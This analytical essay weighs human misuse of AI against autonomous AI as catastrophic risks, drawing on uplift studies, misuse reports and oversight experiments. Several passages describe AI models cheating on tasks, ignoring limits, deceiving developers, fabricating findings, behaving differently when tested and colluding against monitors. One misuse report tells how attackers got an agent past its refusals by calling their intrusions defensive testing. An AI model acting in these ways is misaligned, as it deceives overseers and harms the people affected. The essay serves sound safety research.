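The objection is right that the argument borrows Carlsmith's list. But Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives, while the system in the altered paperclip story does what its user wants. Carlsmith deliberately leaves that kind of catastrophe aside, counting states and companies as human agents, and remarks that human power-seeking seems "plenty dangerous, too". The two arguments are therefore about different dangers, and both could be right.

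The defenders' answer also weakens their case, because if one person can direct only so many systems, human-AI teams can do less harm than autonomous AI of the same ability. Large conspiracies were easy to detect partly because they needed many people, so people directing AI may also leave fewer traces. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard but speaks for neither, worries about governments that use AI systems against their political opponents. He observes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that such systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

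Another weakness of the first premise is that a team can't always use all its members' abilities. Members of the public who described symptoms to chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did when given the full case. An amateur who wants an AI's help with a weapon might fall just as far short of what the AI could do alone. An intelligence agency with specialists and time to practise would probably come closer, so the premise is more convincing for skilled groups.

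### Do dangerous abilities come before long-term planning?

The second premise was easier to accept when AI systems mostly answered questions. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) draws on a 2019 survey of experts and covers scenarios of war, totalitarian rule and social decay. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of that work, many of the most dangerous capabilities might arrive before transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AI-assisted bioweapon design and cyberattacks could come early because they depend more on software than on new hardware.

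By late 2026, AI agents could do much longer tasks. METR defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has reached about a working week and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The older estimate that Margondai and colleagues cited was seven months. Going from a week of work to a year takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at the newer rate and a little over three years at the older one. If time horizons measured everything that a takeover requires, AI systems would need human planners for only a short time.

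METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks it measures agents on are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and that agents do worse on messier work. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

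A plan to gain power is more like these tasks than like a software problem. Opponents respond to it, results come late, and there is no automatic way to check whether a step was wise. The premise still has support as a claim about judgement, but much less as a claim about carrying out long pieces of work.

AI systems also don't need people to tell them how power works. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. A model that has learned from histories of coups and wars can probably describe what someone could do with control of an army or a bank, but that doesn't show that it would use this knowledge for its own ends.

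The clearest contribution people still make is to set the aim. In Barak's view, current models show "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat on a task, or ignore an obvious limit because it is too eager to finish, but its failures are related to the task. Models generally do not pursue unrelated goals in secret while pretending to work on the task.

This suggests replacing the second premise with the claim that AI systems will become able to pursue harmful long-term aims before they adopt such aims by themselves. The new premise fits the evidence from 2026 better, but the near-term safety of autonomous AI then depends on training keeping harmful aims out, rather than on AI being unable to pursue them. A failure in training could end that safety at any time.

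The new version also changes the person's role. Someone who gives an agent a single harmful instruction isn't working in a team with it, because the agent does the whole task autonomously. The danger still comes from a person's choice, but that person needs little skill and can direct many agents at once, so two of the limits on teams no longer apply.

### Is this just dual-use technology?

The third premise is that some people will want to use AI in this way. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect more of them as AI improves. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. AI could similarly reduce the effort needed to gain some kinds of power, so people who would never otherwise have tried might do so.

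A critic can reply that this is only the familiar problem of dual-use technology, since people can also use nuclear physics and biology for good or harm. Defenders of the argument think AI is different because one system can help with many kinds of attack, costs almost nothing to copy, and can keep improving.

The first two differences are real, since a reactor can't help anyone write propaganda and nobody can download enriched uranium. The third is weaker, because other technologies also improve. A familiar problem can still be a large one, as the several narrow escapes in the history of nuclear weapons show. But governments can start on a familiar problem with tools they already have, such as criminal law and controls on materials.

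The same breadth helps defenders. Barak expects AI to eventually help them more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap programming makes bug fixes affordable and even small organisations could have AI agents watching their networks all day. Attackers may still gain for a while by adopting AI sooner. Barak is less sure which side AI favours in biological weapons, where attackers must also obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. These obstacles weaken the step from the third premise to the fourth, since a person may want to cause harm, have a capable AI system and still fail.

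Whether solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would also prevent misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a malicious user. One that follows its developer's rules might refuse a malicious user's requests, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the developer. Alignment could therefore remove most of the danger from autonomous AI and still leave much of the danger from people who misuse it.

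### Decisions during a cyborg period

People who direct AI can also do great damage without malice, because so much depends on their decisions. Kulveit and Hadshar argue in *Cyborg Periods* that the period when human-AI teams outperform either people or AI alone could be pivotal, even if brief. Teams will have more power than people had before and a clearer view of what very advanced AI will look like. They will probably also make the key decisions about deploying it. Once AI systems are clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

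Kulveit and Hadshar think teams could use this power to make AI safer and help people cooperate, or use it unwisely and make inequalities of power worse. The order in which fields change also matters. If AI speeds up coordination between people before it speeds up AI research, governments and companies might agree on limits in time. If AI speeds up research first, they may have to react to systems that already exist.

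This claim supports part of the argument, because it implies that the people directing AI are important for a limited period. But it concerns how much their choices could change the future, not how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. If a team carelessly deployed a misaligned system during a cyborg period, its mistake would be decisive, but the resulting harm would come from autonomous AI. A power-seeking team would most need its human members for work like broad long-term planning, which Kulveit and Hadshar placed in the human period.

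### Teams as a defence

If teams are more capable than AI systems alone, they can also protect people from those systems. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that an AI system with long-term goals would face people aided by powerful AI systems that pursue only short-term goals, not the unaided people that discussions of AI takeover often assume. They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI systems.

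Barak and Edelman define a short-term goal as a piece of work that someone can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until the company has tried it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build powerful AI systems with long-term goals, but they deny that such systems would dominate. They argue that for people to lose control, AI systems with only short-term goals would have to be far less useful than those with long-term goals in several important fields.

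One argument for this view is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Complex weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until a simple rule does as well. If business and politics are similar, an AI chief executive would gain less from its extra ability than an AI engineer would.

Training is another obstacle. If a system gets a reward only after H actions, and each action has a probability p of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability (1 − p)ᴴ. With p at 1%, it succeeds in 37% of attempts when H is 100, but only about once in 23,000 attempts when H is 1,000. A chess program can back out of a dead end and try another move, but a company usually can't undo its decisions. Barak and Edelman also expect that researchers could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, and that people could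 check plans they would not have found themselves.

Their evidence about leaders is less convincing. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran large companies averaged 6.7 on cognitive ability, while future doctors averaged 7.4. Barak and Edelman infer that processing information quickly is not what matters most in a good leader. But companies may choose leaders for reasons other than how well they will perform, and we can infer little from differences between people about a system far outside the human range. A reader also commented under the essay that an AI system would need to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage.

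What happened to human-engine teams in chess, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote, is a reason for caution here too. Their argument holds only if real-world strategy differs enough from chess that a human leader remains useful, or at least doesn't become a serious handicap.

If they are right, people with short-term AI systems could monitor other AI systems and make software harder to attack. These defences would also work against malicious people, so the same investment would reduce both risks. But the attacker may also be a human-AI team, in which case having a human leader would give neither side an advantage. The outcome would then depend on which side had more computing power, better information or an easier task.

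Barak's 2026 essay relies less on the difference between short and long horizons. It describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and whose reasoning summary ran to 125 pages. Barak concludes that this model can conceive and execute long-term plans. This departs less from the 2022 argument than it seems to, because a proof counts as a short-term goal under the 2022 definition, however many steps it takes. Anyone with the right training, or a proof checker, can evaluate it when it is finished. The result shows that AI can sustain long reasoning, but not that an AI chief executive would outperform a human one with AI advisers.

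Barak now puts more weight on bounded misalignment. If models don't share a hidden aim, they can monitor one another, and adding monitors raises the chance of catching a failure, though extra monitors would be useless if the models colluded. Barak describes bounded misalignment as an impression of current models, doesn't define it precisely, and can't rule out that more capable models will scheme. Even without scheming, misalignment could cause extreme harm as companies use AI for riskier work, including building its successors.

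### The case that autonomous AI is the greater danger

Others think autonomous AI could soon be the greater danger. According to a summary by the Effective Altruism Forum, *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* argues that companies and armies have strong reasons to build AI agents with goals. Developers train these systems instead of specifying their behaviour, so they can't easily verify what the goals are. Safety methods become less reliable as systems learn to recognise tests and encounter new situations. Superhuman agents whose goals differ even slightly from human values could then cause a catastrophe without malice.

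Carlsmith describes a pressure that would shorten the period in which people direct AI. People can check what AI systems do, but they slow the systems down more as the systems get faster and better. A company or an army that wants to win therefore has a reason to remove the people. A criminal group would have the same reason, and its rivals might remove their people first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, goes further and questions whether anyone is in charge. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Kokotajlo adds that nobody yet decides what values those minds have, because alignment is unsolved. On this view, a person who gives orders to such a system may only appear to direct it.

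AI 2027 shows how this could happen with people present throughout. In Barak's description, each AI model helps build and align the next one, until a misaligned model deceives its developers and makes its successor worse. The developers still issue instructions, but the result serves an aim none of them chose. Barak finds this scenario more realistic than stories of a single sudden escape, but thinks it is less likely than it once seemed and expects warning signs.

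The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI systems will keep following instructions as they become more capable. If they do, the people giving the instructions are the main concern. If they stop before anyone notices, malicious and well-meaning users could both lose control of them. Evidence from current models supports Barak's view, but it can't show what stronger models will do, particularly if they behave differently when they recognise a test.

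### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe might happen without a malicious person or a power-seeking AI system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers produce most goods and earn the money to buy them. Governments rely on people's taxes and work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens reasonably satisfied. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

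Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind one that doesn't. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to voters. People might stay comfortable for a time while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

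Barak is less worried about the economic part of this, at least while democracy lasts. If AI causes widespread economic pain, voters will demand a response, and faster growth could help pay for it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of economic power to weaken democracy itself. Timing matters because voters who act early still have the influence to get a response.

Gradual disempowerment weakens the claim that people directing AI are the larger risk, as well as the assumption that either people or AI must be to blame. In this scenario, people direct AI systems at every step without anyone directing the overall outcome, so neither stopping malicious users nor making each system obey its instructions would prevent it. The claim that teams will cause the first grave harms could still be true, because gradual disempowerment would probably take longer than an attack.

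Barak's guess about how AI might go badly combines several of these dangers. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government responds by restricting new models to AI laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme, and each side fears the other until one strikes first. A human-AI team causes the first grave harm in this example, as the argument predicts, but most of the damage comes from how governments respond.

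## What misuse cases and uplift studies show

The danger from people directing AI depends partly on uplift, which is augmentation (T − H) measured on tasks that could help someone cause harm. An uplift study gives some people access to an AI system and compares them with similar people who have only the internet. The comparison group has the internet because anyone planning an attack would have it too.

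A study that compares novices using the internet with novices using AI can measure uplift, but explaining that uplift requires a third arm in which the AI system works alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices solve 10% of a set of problems with the internet and 30% with AI. If the AI system alone solves 60%, the novices are limiting the result, and a more practised person could do more harm with the same system. If it solves 30% alone, the novices are probably just passing on its answers, and the danger will grow mainly when better systems arrive.

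### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a study with all three arms, using eight sets of biology problems relevant to both medicine and biological weapons. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

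Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. AI access multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long design task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58% on it and those with AI 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think the paper turned the task from finding knowledge into interpreting it. That would mean much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with searching. But their analysis of participants' written responses suggests that AI helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information, so the explanation remains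 open. (They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of this task.)

Novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half for most of the written ones. A novice with AI and plenty of time can therefore beat a hurried expert, which is still worrying because an attacker may have plenty of time.

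The AI systems alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Most of the AI scores came from a single prompt with no chance to search or revise, so they could understate what the models can do. The best model's scores could also overstate what a novice would get, because the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results. On a test about working with pathogens, the average model and the novices with AI both scored 41%.

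One set of questions gave some evidence of synergy. On 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But 28% of 18 questions is only about five correct answers, and a few participants had found some of the questions online.

On most sets, then, the person limited the team's performance. Novices who deferred more to the AI scored higher, much as the ChatBench workers would have done better by giving GPT-4o more weight. Participants with AI were also overconfident, scoring about 45% when they said they were completely certain. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks of work.

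### Biology in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the uplift carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, in daily four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI models were of the same generation as those in the computer study and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

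Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). A pooled analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also got through almost every intermediate step.

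Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI of mid-2025 did not make novices substantially more likely to complete complex laboratory procedures, though it may have helped modestly. They also think computer-based tests may overestimate how useful AI is in a laboratory.

So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Completion rates fall quickly when people must succeed at several tasks in a row. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three tasks finishes all three only about 6% of the time.

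The trial makes very large uplift unlikely for novices like these. In the computer study, AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16. If it had multiplied the odds of finishing in the trial by as much, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four, a completion rate of 23%. That is 3.4 times the internet group's rate, which is above the interval's upper limit of 2.62 times for the main outcome.

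The study also had no AI-only arm, which would have required robots because a chatbot can't handle a pipette. Without one, the scores alone can't show whether the people or the AI held the teams back. One clue is that both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see techniques demonstrated. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on hands-on skill.

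The AI caused some of the failures. In a task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could remove that obstacle even if people's hands-on skills did not improve.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A determined group could have more experience and more time than these participants, and newer models are more capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly unable to meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous biology, but that it can't rule this out for current ones. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

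### How attackers divided the work

Records of actual misuse show who tries to cause harm with AI and which tasks they delegate to it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

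Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and decided at a few points whether to go further and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

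The case weakens a reassuring point about human-AI teams, that a person can direct only a limited number of systems at once. These operators ran several intrusions in parallel with little effort. The case doesn't show how much uplift AI gave them, because nobody knows what the same well-resourced group would have achieved without it.

By 2026, attackers with fewer resources were working similarly. Anthropic describes state groups, criminals and lone individuals who set the targets and reviewed what was stolen, while their AI agents did most of the work of breaking in. Some criminals did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI. One activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaigning platform.

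Most recorded misuse was less autonomous than this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used AI to develop attack tools, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

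Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the case's risk score, which fits the idea that AI can replace skill. But the score combines the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it measures how concerning a case is rather than how much damage it did. Skilled attackers could still cause far more harm than unskilled ones.

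### Influence campaigns

AI had a smaller part in two influence campaigns that OpenAI made public in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank and an Iranian one built around fake journalists.

The Russian operators recruited people in Latin America to do research for the think tank. These employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what the think tank published seems to have been the employees' original work, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

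The part of the campaign that spread furthest relied on deceiving people. The operators reported posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold activities featuring a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one of these events, and coverage in Poland drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. But in their reports, the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

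The Iranian operators benefited more from AI. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write such convincing text a few years ago. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

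That contrast fits a point Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made in 2024. According to KQED, he said AI helps propagandists produce and translate more material but doesn't solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way. The Iranian operators solved it by getting established outlets to publish them. OpenAI found another Russian campaign with an elaborate website of copied and misattributed academic work, but it seems to have reached few people.

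### Aim, skill and access

A person can contribute three things to a harmful project: the aim (the decision to cause a particular harm), the skill to carry it out, and access to money or the physical world, including laboratories, hardware, staff and contacts. The recorded cases differ in which of these the people involved supplied.

| Case | Aim | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 intrusions | People | Mostly AI, with people checking results | Little needed beyond computers and AI accounts |
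| Russian influence campaign | People | Mostly people | Local staff and schools |
| Iranian influence campaign | People | People and AI | Outlets willing to publish |
| Weapons software, 2025–26 | People | People and AI | Hardware the people already had |

The last row covers four of the weapons cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, in which people used Claude to write or improve software for weapons they already had the expertise and hardware to work on. For example, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's five biology cases also involved working scientists, at least some of whom seemed to have suitable laboratories. The company does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

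Access is therefore still a real barrier to weapons and to influence campaigns that reach many people. It is a much weaker barrier to hacking, because the target is already online. The cost of AI may not stop a hacker either, since the activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen AI accounts. AI can also help people seek funding. In one of the biology cases, Claude drafted a complete research grant application in about an hour.

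Skill is the human contribution that AI replaces most easily. In the computer-based biology study, AI gave novices knowledge they lacked, and in the intrusions it did most of the technical work. People still had to check the AI's claims, and the laboratory trial doesn't show how much of the remaining difficulty was physical. If AI continues to replace skill faster than access, the danger will grow first where skill was the main barrier, as in hacking. For biological weapons, the people who gain most may be those who already have a laboratory but lack the expertise to misuse it. Neither biology study tested this group.

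In all the recorded attacks, people chose the aim. In the 2025 intrusions, the attackers had to hide it from Claude by saying that it was doing defensive security testing. One of the weapons projects, a Russian drone swarm, was meant to select targets and attack without human approval, but people had still decided what the drones were for. These cases support the premise that some people will use AI for harm, and are consistent with the claim that AI systems can pursue harmful aims before they adopt any of their own.

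### Who gets caught

Companies detect only some misuse, and the cases they publish are not a random sample. Linvill thinks the Russian operators' habit of reporting to their superiors through ChatGPT helped get them caught. More careful operators, or those running a model on their own computers, may never appear in such reports. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Nobody can use these collections to estimate how common each kind of attack is or how often attacks succeed.

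How these cases were selected matters most for the question of who sets the aim. Investigators look for customers who break the rules, so every case they find starts with a person. An AI system that caused harm without being asked to would not normally lead to a banned account. These cases therefore can't show that people cause more harm than autonomous AI does, even though people set the aim in all of them.

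Evidence about autonomous AI comes mainly from failures during ordinary work, such as the cheating and ignored limits that Barak describes. Claude also invented findings during the 2025 intrusions, without the operators asking it to. This hindered the attackers, but the same failure in a hospital could harm a patient. Such failures are hard to weigh against deliberate attacks because investigators record the two differently. A fair comparison would require first collecting serious incidents involving AI, whether or not anyone intended the harm, and then identifying who or what had set the aim in each.

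## Experiments on people and AI judging AI outputs together

Whether a person or an AI system sets a harmful aim, an overseer has to notice the harm in what the system produces. The overseer judges a statement, a plan or a transcript, and the verdict is right or wrong, as it is when a doctor reads an X-ray. Researchers can therefore score people, AI systems and teams on this task as they would on any other.

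Developers use human verdicts on AI outputs to train AI systems, so if people approve answers that look good but are wrong, the next system learns to produce more of them. AI systems can also check outputs, often more accurately than people, but they may share blind spots with the systems they check. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people check AI systems, in the hope that this will still work when the systems are more capable than people.

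Researchers have tried two ways of combining human and AI verdicts to take advantage of the fact that people and AI make different errors. Assistance shows a person some AI output before the person judges, while routing collects separate verdicts and picks one for each case. Assistance can undermine routing, because it may lead people to repeat the AI system's errors, and routing gains nothing from a person who makes the same errors as the AI. Three studies tested both methods, and Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on all of them.

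### Checking facts with a search engine

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini had given to real users, and specially trained raters decided which were accurate. The researchers then trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran this checker 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

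The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, who were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote.

The routing rule used the human majority verdict whenever the AI checker's confidence was 62% or lower. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI checker was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Gaining 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences adds 1.6 points overall, so the team scored 89.3%, higher than either the AI checker or people alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. But the team beat the AI checker alone at a range of thresholds, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of threshold.

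They then tested whether help from the AI checker could improve people's verdicts on the uncertain sentences, where the checker was less accurate than the people it was helping. Nine groups each saw a different selection of its output, and a tenth group worked without help. Only one selection made people significantly more accurate. It showed search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

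Seeing the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI checker's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the checker was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help. Showing the checker's confidence as well did not prevent this over-reliance, and neither did several warnings that the output could be misleading.

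In a further round, the majority verdicts of people who saw the quotations were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, raising the team's score to 91.3%. Part of this improvement may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people working without help scored 82.7% individually across all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing with their verdicts reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the AI checker's full output made them less accurate.

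### Trying the same methods on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these gains extend beyond fact-checking. The researchers compared 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items covering expert knowledge, web research, long documents, puzzles and deception. In the deception items, people read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. For the routing tests, the researchers dropped one set of questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and the other 952 for the test.

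GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule for choosing between their answers 69.3%. The rule's gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini is about four items out of 952, far too few to rule out chance. The human majority was right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have scored about 78%. The reverse was true about three times as often, so a routing rule had to pick the right answer in more than three quarters of the disagreements to beat GPT-5-mini alone.

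To test assistance, the researchers chose the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such items in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items that GPT-5-mini got right, which accounted for about two thirds of the overall gain. They improved by 5.3 points on the 76 items it got wrong, which could be due to chance.

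The help mainly let people recognise right answers and did little to help them spot wrong ones. This describes the pattern more accurately than "over-reliance", the term Xu and colleagues use. People did often accept wrong suggestions, but they were right on 24.6% of GPT-5-mini's errors with help and 19.3% without it, so the suggestions didn't make them worse at correcting errors.

Another form of assistance broke each question into parts. GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and GPT-5-mini combined the results. This worked for some questions made up of separate look-ups. Accuracy on the uncertain web research questions rose from 45% to 55%, but there were only 20 of them.

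The method gave the wrong answer on all 17 uncertain deception items. Without it, the human majority was right on 9 and GPT-5-mini on 14. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked with a user about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke this case into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and cats. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who answered them had no chance to report it.

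### A larger study of safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 items closer to the work of an overseer. For each item, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a message from an AI system was deceptive, or whether an AI agent was sabotaging its task. The study had 416 raters, also from Prolific, and used the most common answer of three raters on each item.

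People scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. To beat Sonnet, a team needed to settle only about 55% of these disagreements correctly.

A second AI system would have been a less useful partner for Sonnet than a person. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.41 for people and an AI system. Always choosing the correct judgment when the two partners disagreed would have scored 78% to 79% on the test items for people paired with one of these systems, and 75% for the two systems paired with each other.

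These figures probably overstate what people could add. Random mistakes also lower a correlation, and perfect selection counts lucky guesses as skill. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the AI system's errors, but there would be no way to route only those questions to them. Better evidence comes from types of item where one side was right in most of the disagreements. In one group of household instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet also mistook 31 honest reports about share trading for deception when people judged them correctly, while people made the opposite mistake only twice.

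Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares how people did with and without help on the items each AI system got wrong and the items it got right by itself.

| Assistance | Correction rate without help | Correction rate with help | Change in accuracy where the AI was right |
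|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and to 64.5% with Gemini's parts. A company that tracked only this figure would think the assistance was harmless or slightly useful. But with a correction rate of 20.6%, perfect selection between people and Sonnet would score only about 72%, down from 78.0%. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's parts, while it rose on safe plans.

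Offering several answers did not make people much better at finding the right one. People who picked from Sonnet's list could not see which answer was its top choice. Yet on one set of deception questions, when that choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, a chatbot told a user that their demographic group was statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working without help called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's answers did not.

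Routing gained almost nothing either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better member of the pair. Some rules did better when they pooled all the test items. For example, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but perfect selection would have scored 79.1%.

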